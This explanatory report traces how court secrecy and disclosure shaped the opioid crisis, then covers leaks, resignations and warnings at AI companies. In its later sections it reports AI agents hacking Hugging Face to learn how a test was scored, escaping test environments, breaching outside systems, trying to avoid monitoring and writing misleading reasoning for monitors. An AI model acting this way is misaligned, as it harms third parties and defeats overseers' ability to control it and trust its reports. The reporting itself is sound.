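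The pill-shipment data are the clearest example of information that federal officials had all along and did not use. Companies that make or trade in opioids must report their transactions to the government. Dan Polster, the federal judge overseeing nearly 2,000 opioid lawsuits, kept the data sealed, and the *Washington Post* and a West Virginia newspaper appealed. In June 2019 an appeals court found that he had not given adequate reasons for the secrecy, and the data came out that year. They showed that companies shipped more than 100 billion pills across the country between 2006 and 2014. *Diverting Data and Drugs*, a study of 1.4 million internal records from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, examines why such thorough record-keeping failed to prevent the crisis.

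### Measuring court secrecy and its cost

In 2017, Reuters set out to learn how common such sealing was. According to Levine and Girion, software first searched for signs of sealed material in 90 million court actions from 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. Judges had allowed sealing in at least 65% of product liability cases. Four reporters then spent several months checking the records of the 115 large product cases. They could not read the sealed papers, so they used unredacted passages and other public filings to identify the 55 cases with sealed health and safety evidence. In at least 31 of the 115 cases, judges had sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence.

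The reporters counted a case only if public records made the nature of the sealed evidence clear, so they may have missed some. Secrecy is less common in the courts as a whole than in large product cases. Engstrom and colleagues found at least one sealed document in only about 3% of federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011, and in about 10% of those that reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge may decide a case without a trial.

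The number of lives that earlier disclosure would have saved is much harder to estimate. Reuters notes that 245,000 people died of opioid overdoses in the 12 years between Stephens's ruling and the leak, while the evidence was sealed. Disclosure could have saved only some of them. Many had never taken OxyContin, and heroin and then fentanyl drove later phases of the epidemic, as ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* explains. Disclosure may also have had little effect on prescribing, since doctors kept prescribing the drug after Purdue admitted in its 2007 plea that it had misled them about addiction. Evidence on 12-hour dosing might have had more effect because it bore directly on how patients took the pills.

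The Reuters series led to a congressional hearing in 2019 but not to a new federal rule. In 2020 the law professor Eugene Volokh and two advocacy groups proposed that sealed documents in federal civil cases become public 60 days after a case ends, unless the court renews the seal. Engstrom and colleagues report that the committee responsible for the rules is inclined not to change them. The proposal would have made secrecy in federal cases harder to maintain by default, but it would not have bound Stephens, a state judge.

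### What the companies paid and disclosed

By 2019 Purdue faced thousands of lawsuits, and it filed for bankruptcy that year. It then pleaded guilty to federal crimes for a second time and accepted a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, according to the US Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The company would not pay most of this in cash. It owed $225 million of the forfeiture up front, and the department was willing to credit money that went to state and local governments against the rest.

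The first bankruptcy plan would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits, even those brought by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court could not impose this protection. The states then negotiated a new deal that took more money from the family, according to NJBIZ's *NJ to get $125M from $7.4B nationwide opioid settlement*. Under the new deal, creditors could keep their right to sue the Sacklers by accepting a smaller payment.

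A judge approved the new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. It is worth about $7.4 billion, and the Sacklers are to pay about $6.5 billion of that over 15 years. Purdue closed, and its business passed to Knoa Pharma, a company with a public mission to treat addiction and reverse overdoses. Richard Sackler was still resisting part of the deal in October 2026, when the bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of his Connecticut mansion, which is meant to help fund the deal (Colliander (2026), in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

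Only about $850 million, or 11% of the total, will go to individuals and families, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. The Daily Record (2026) reported that some victims may receive nothing because they cannot prove that Purdue, rather than a generic competitor, made the pills they took. Millions of Purdue's own records survive, but victims need old prescription records to support these claims, and many no longer have them.

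Drug distributors and the consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised on opioid sales, also settled. In the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *State AG Perspective Exposing the Truth*, state attorneys general put the industry's total payments at tens of billions of dollars and say they rejected attempts to keep the evidence sealed or have it returned. MPR News' *Opioid litigation brings company secrets into the public eye* (2019) had warned that companies might pay billions in return for new secrecy agreements.

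The documents went into a searchable public archive that UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run as an extension of UCSF's tobacco collection. In 2022 it held 1.5 million documents, including more than 114,000 from McKinsey, according to Johns Hopkins' *Documenting Pharma's Role in the Opioid Crisis*. By January 2025 the papers of two other manufacturers, Teva and Allergan, alone numbered more than 1.3 million. The archive lets researchers study sales tactics across the industry, but most of the documents appeared long after the marketing they describe.

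### When the response went too far

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It recommended reducing a patient's dose if the benefits no longer outweighed the harms. Some states and health systems turned this advice into dose limits with few exceptions, according to *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*. Prescribing fell, but some patients who had taken opioids for years had their doses cut whether or not the drugs were harming them.

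Alicia Agnoli led a 2021 study, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, of patients who had been on stable daily opioid doses equivalent to at least 50 milligrams of morphine. Overdoses were more common after a taper, defined as a dose reduction of at least 15%. A follow-up by Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared 19,377 patients before a taper and in the second year after it began. The rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher by then, and the rate of mental health crises was 52% higher.

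Comparing patients with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as sex or childhood history, but it can't rule out that a doctor cut the dose because the patient was already getting worse. Other studies disagree about the danger of reducing doses. The study of dose limits followed 199,836 people and linked gradual tapering to a small increase in overdose or suicide, but found no significant difference for abrupt stopping. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose among people*, a Canadian study, found no link between tapering and overdose in patients without an opioid addiction. About 70% of its sample took less than the 50-milligram minimum in Agnoli's study.

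Timing may matter too. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose Among Long-Term Higher-Dose Opioid* reports a lower overdose risk when doctors began tapering within three months after a patient became a long-term, high-dose user. Together, the studies give more reason to avoid starting long-term use, or to end it early, than to force patients to reduce doses they have taken for years. Six years after issuing its guideline, the CDC (2022) revised it and warned that stopping long-term, high-dose treatment was associated with mental health crises, overdoses and deaths.

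Little, if any, of this overcorrection can be traced to internal documents. The CDC issued its guideline in March 2016, two months before the *Los Angeles Times* published Purdue's sealed records and years before the prosecutors' memo and Sackler's testimony came out. States and health systems imposed the rigid limits by misapplying medical advice. Later revelations may have made politicians less willing to relax them, but none of these studies tests that.

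After the 2007 guilty plea, the psychiatrist Sally Satel wrote that prosecutors were demonising OxyContin and would make it harder for patients in pain to get help. OxyContin sales the following year suggest that the plea itself did not have that effect.

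## Leaks and warnings from AI companies, 2024 to August 2026

AI companies have sometimes changed a policy within days of a news story, without any court order, whereas judges and prosecutors held Purdue's papers for years while the company went on selling OxyContin. The quick changes at AI companies tended to follow the release of a specific document that outsiders could check. Employees' broader safety warnings also drew attention, but the changes that followed came more slowly and are harder to attribute to the warnings.

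### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI tied departing employees' shares to signing non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had used these agreements since at least 2017, and they lasted for life. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, or the ability to sell them. Those who signed took on unlimited liability for any financial or reputational harm they later caused OpenAI.

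Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative, or AIWI, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, says he risked about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X within days, writing that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and should have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. On 22 May Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of leaked documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and two other executives had signed papers containing the provisions, and that some employees had only a week to accept the terms or forfeit their shares. The signatures don't prove that Altman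 had read the clause, but they made his explanation harder to believe.

The next day, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would, and it dropped the clause from its exit papers. It also released most former staff from their promises not to disparage the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

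AIWI says that the agreements had bound more than 500 people and that only five have been publicly confirmed as released. This does not contradict OpenAI, because most people released from a contract have no reason to announce it.

The papers showed that employees who thought an OpenAI product was dangerous had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, but they did not show that any product was dangerous. The reversal made later warnings less financially risky, though other restrictions remained in dispute. In July, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then asked Altman whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, and how many employees had sought its permission to speak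 to federal authorities.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

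The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share that information. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff criticise them openly while protecting trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first.

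The letter included no internal documents or test results, and did not identify any model as dangerous. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's remark to the *New York Times* that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first there". Outsiders could not confirm or refute this. But the signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, so they may have had details they could not share.

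OpenAI had largely met the demand about non-disparagement before the letter appeared, but the other demands took longer. It published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the complaint to the regulator. Transformer found that the policy had few specific guarantees. Reports under the policy go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. In late 2025, Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish such a policy.

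Grassley cited the letter when he wrote to Altman, and in May 2025 he introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. California enacted its own whistleblower protections in SB 53 that September. The letter may have helped both efforts, but the leaked contracts and the complaint to the regulator had publicized the same problem within the same three months.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, states that the rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and write a paragraph arguing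 that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them but before the story ran. Andy Stone, its spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", although several departments had approved them. Stone also said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. The company declined to release the new version, so readers could not check the correction.

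The day after the story, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In *Kids Deserve Protection* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), he demanded every draft of the rules and documents showing who had decided to change them. Ten days later, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, citing the Meta document. They represented 42 states and two territories, according to Quartz.

Reporters had already found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, and Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the chatbots in 2023. The document added proof that the company had permitted the behaviour. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but that it is another matter when the people running the company "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming" (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads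 44 States*, 2025). The tobacco papers had also been valuable as evidence of intent. Neither Skrmetti nor Hawley could tell from Meta's rules how often its chatbots had held such conversations, or with how many children.

About two weeks after the story, Meta said it was training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm and suicide with them. It also temporarily limited teenagers' access to some AI characters, according to Singh (2025), in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*. In January 2026, it paused teenagers' access to all its AI characters worldwide while it developed a version for them (Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*).

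The leak clearly led to the August changes, since Meta acted on the passages that Reuters had asked about. The January pause has other possible explanations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) notes that the pause came the week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children, and that Character.AI, a rival facing several lawsuits, had already banned teenagers from its chatbots. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant during the pause.

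### Staff accounts from xAI

The public saw the problem at Elon Musk's company xAI before most insiders' accounts appeared. By June 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, were complaining that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would undress real women in photographs on request. Such images spread much faster and more widely after xAI built its image-editing tools into X that December. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

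In early February 2026 the *Washington Post* published *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. One worker estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone, though this was a personal impression, not a measurement.

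Musk and the two companies did not answer the *Post*'s detailed questions. In January, Musk had said he was not aware of Grok producing any naked images of minors, and that it would refuse to make anything illegal. That month X also promised to block edits that put real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. The *Post* found that American users could still make them in the Grok app.

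Because X announced these limits before the *Post*'s article, the article can't have caused them. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union had also opened investigations by then. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists a French police raid among the article's consequences. That is doubtful, because although police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, the day after the article, they did so as part of an investigation into alleged political interference that had begun in January 2025 (The Star, *France summons Musk, raids X offices as deepfake backlash grows*, 2026). Prosecutors had since widened it to include the images. Branch (2026) observed in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* that America's allies were cracking down while the US government largely stood aside.

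An earlier warning came at a more useful time, three months before xAI gave everyone with an X account the editing tools. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated sexual material involving children. According to AIWI, more than 30 current and former workers spoke to the reporter.

The September story also noted that xAI had filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of suspected child abuse material in the United States. Outsiders could check that figure. In April 2026 Wifredo Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, told Grassley that the company had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 so far in 2026. The increase could mean that xAI was looking harder, that there was more material to find, or both. Fernández gave no monthly figures, so it is unclear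 whether reporting rose after the story.

### Anthropic's exposed draft

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unannounced model called Claude Mythos. A reporter at Fortune found the files and asked two security researchers to examine them. After she contacted Anthropic, the company closed public access. It also confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers and called it "a step change" in AI performance.

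The draft's warning about cybersecurity was Anthropic's own judgement, and readers could not check it without the tests behind it. It is not clear that Anthropic wanted to hide the warning, since the draft was a blog post it was considering publishing. The exposure probably made the warning public some weeks or months earlier. There is little sign that it changed how Anthropic released the model. The company had already limited access to a few customers, and according to Quartz it said it was moving carefully because of the model's power.

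Closing the files fixed only the immediate fault. Five days after the first story, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also accidentally released the code behind Claude Code, its popular programming tool.

### How AIWI counts success

AIWI has made the fullest attempt to record what happens after AI insiders speak up. It began with more than 70 whistleblowing cases from AI and technology companies and has published 22 that concern AI safety or the leading AI developers. Six involve named people, including Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen. AIWI chose the other 16, which rely largely on anonymous sources, from 30 such cases it tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. It worked from published material and invited the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies, but did not contact the companies.

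According to AIWI, all six named cases had an effect on the company. However, AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect, so a company that drew scrutiny but changed nothing would qualify. AIWI credits only two cases with significantly influencing new laws: Kokotajlo and the other signatories with SB 53, and Haugen with the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Even this may be an overstatement, because AIWI acknowledges in its newsletter that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and policy is unknown.

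The rate of two cases in 22, or 9%, probably overstates how often speaking up leads to a law. AIWI wants insiders to come forward and asks readers to share the stories with insiders, so it has a reason to favour encouraging examples. The collection also misses warnings that nobody noticed. If, for every published case, there were four unreported warnings that led to no law, the rate would fall to just under 2%. AIWI does record some bad outcomes, such as that of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

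The 16 anonymous cases include one about slow progress on Stargate, a data-centre project, and one about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to non-profit critics, some of whom spoke under their own names. AIWI attributes six of the 16 to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its own list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

### Do documents bring faster corrections?

OpenAI offers the closest comparison because the leaked contracts and the open letter concerned the same company within a few weeks, and Kokotajlo was involved in both disputes. The company dropped the non-disparagement clause about a week after the first report and a day after Vox published the signed papers. It took four months to publish a whistleblowing policy. However, the letter also asked for more, and an anonymous channel that reaches regulators takes longer to build than a contract clause takes to delete.

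Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, complained publicly in 2024 that the company's image generator made violent and sexualised pictures. Anyone could test his claim without a leaked document, by using the generator. Microsoft updated some of its safety features but kept the product on the market.

Strong evidence doesn't always lead a company to change its practices, though. The *Post* obtained and verified instructions telling one of Grok's companion chatbots to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". They were as specific as Meta's rules, but xAI did not respond, and the *Post* reported no change to them. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut testing of its most important models from months to days. AIWI says that METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, corroborated the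 account. It lists debate and congressional scrutiny as the results, but no return to longer tests.

How much a correction would hurt the company's business helps explain the difference. OpenAI said it had never used its power to cancel shares, so it lost little by giving it up. Meta could delete a few indefensible passages about children and keep its chatbots. But longer safety tests would delay OpenAI's products, and xAI competes partly by offering a companion designed to hold users' attention. A leaked document seems most likely to bring a quick correction when the company can't deny the practice and can easily give it up. Five cases are too few to establish this, but it fits them better than the idea that leaked documents lead to corrections while warnings don't.

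### Tracing leakers

Leaking specific documents is also riskier for the leaker. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to AIWI's summary, the tool could read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it a news article, and it compared the text with internal material to find which employees had access to the information. The report relied on a single anonymous source. AIWI gives no reply from OpenAI and does not say whether the tool identified anyone.

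Such a tool would work best against detailed leaks. If an article quotes one document open to 400 employees and another open to 60, and only eight people could open both, the company has eight suspects. A general complaint that managers rush safety tests could have come from almost anyone. Insiders who know about the tool therefore have a reason to stay vague, which makes their warnings harder to check. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to trace leaks, because the same systems hold trade secrets and plans for unreleased products.

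Other companies have used legal pressure. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company. Another AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group campaigned for it to publish details of its whistleblowing system. AIWI's founder declined to name the company.

AIWI believes that fear of retaliation is pushing insiders towards anonymity, citing the 16 anonymous safety cases it found in a single year, compared with six named ones in nearly a decade. But it is still adding cases from its longer list, so six is not the full number of people who spoke under their own names. Reporters also follow AI companies much more closely than they did in 2018, when the earliest named case began, and would probably find more anonymous sources even if employees were no more afraid.

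## The resignations and leaks of autumn 2026 and the political response

The most widely read warning from an AI insider in 2026 was signed but included no documents. The strongest evidence of danger came from the companies, which announced during the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Politicians who acted in the autumn had heard about both the warning and the announcements. The only clues to which influenced them more are the dates and wording of their proposals.

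### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of them coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their results. Altman called it the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

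OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. By September, the public knew, without any leak, that such break-ins could happen, but didn't know how often models attempted them.

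### Jacob Coxon's posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

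Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making this decision alone, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

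Coxon published no test results, emails or memos, so outsiders could not check his claim that executives express fear in private and choose calmer words for the press. Several colleagues supported him in public, however. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), agreed with Coxon that staff believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at above 10% within the next decade. According to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist said the time called for extreme caution.

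Hubinger agreed with Coxon less than some readers assumed. Coxon's deadline was only a few years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, but Hubinger said it was trying its best. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) notes that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. His 10% figure was a personal estimate, not an experimental result. His statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" was better supported, because he runs that research and would know if a plan existed. That statement, which he published himself, was the closest thing to an internal risk finding in the exchange.

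Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post reached 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account. That is plausible, but the July incident, in which AI agents broke into an outside company two years after Leike's post, may also explain part of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In it he raised the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves, including at Anthropic. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But they disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his plan let Anthropic set its own speed while outside evaluators watched.

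### What the critics found

Critics looked into Coxon's career and the timing of his posts. He reportedly joined Anthropic only in July, so he had been there for ten weeks at most, and he worked on building models rather than on safety. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Some critics also suggested that groups funding AI safety fellowships were backing him, but paddo found the evidence weak.

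Giving the *Journal* a head start shows planning, which is normal for anyone who wants a resignation to be noticed, but it doesn't bear on whether he was right. His short stay at Anthropic is a better objection, at least to his claims about its leaders, whom he had little time to observe. He knew OpenAI much better, but the senior people who most fully endorsed his account worked at Anthropic. He left before his first Anthropic shares vested, which suggests he was sincere.

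### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed more incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources said these included escapes from test environments, website hijacking and attempts to avoid monitoring. The count included failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

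As with Facebook's one-in-three slide, the number of escape attempts means little without the total number of runs. Anthropic had just reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where escaping was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. Mills says that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more, so a total in the tens of thousands is believable and could still be a small share of runs. But a low rate is only partly reassuring, since the Hugging Face attack was a single incident.

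OpenAI did not dispute the number in its reply to Axios. Its spokesperson said the company had paused before and expected to do so again. Altman admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Anthropic had commissioned an outside organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Neither company published a breakdown by severity, which would have been more informative than the total.

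### David Robinson and a leaked draft bill

David Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic* saying that the company's "culture is broken". His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that releasing products, looking for problems and then improving safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants.

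OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's case is easier to assess than Coxon's because he cited the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had already confirmed. He had also seen the preparation for a dozen launches. Readers can accept his account of trial and error and still disagree about the culture, since most software improves that way. Trial and error becomes a bad method when one error could be catastrophic, and the dispute is over how close AI is to that point.

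OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure. Colleagues who heard of both would still have noticed that Robinson, who made his criticisms in an essay, left on his own terms, while the researchers suspected of a leak were fired.

The clearest document leak that autumn was a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than under existing law. The draft contained no finding about risk, but it let outsiders compare Anthropic's public warnings with what the company was asking for in private.

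### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios published a second report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

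Outsiders could confirm that the companies had models much stronger than the ones they sold, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they couldn't check whether the models were hard to control. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but some worked outside the two companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. So the story shows that there was serious disagreement, but not what share of employees held each view.

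An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back again even if doing so hurt the company.

### The response in Washington and the courts

The table sets the political and legal response beside these events.

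| 2026 | Incidents and statements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Two House members release a draft AI bill |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, is before the House from 23 July |
| 8–13 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Amodei reply | Reuters reports Senate talks on a separate bill |
| 14–18 September | AI executives' calls for a slowdown unsettle markets | Senators press for a vote; subscribers sue four AI companies |
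| 24–29 September | More OpenAI incidents emerge; first Axios report | Senate talks stall; White House Accord |
| October | Robinson's essay; Anthropic's draft bill leaks | |
| November | Second Axios report, on the 24th | Nonprofits and California sue; three House members outline a new bill |
| 1–4 December | | Three frontier AI proposals stand in Congress; the White House sets a deadline for auditors |

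In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were still negotiating an AI bill and had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill had not been introduced, so it had no sponsors. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) nevertheless described Cruz as co-sponsoring new legislation with Klobuchar and Thune.

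Aides and lobbyists told Reuters that the negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, who would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The measure would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

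On 10 September, the bill looked likely to appear within days. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that the talks were at a standstill and that their committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said existing powers were enough, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments and "Super Intelligence" as the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters,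 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

By 4 December three serious proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
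- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but a company would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three.

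Three groups of plaintiffs sued AI companies in autumn 2026. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026). On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

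### Warnings or incidents?

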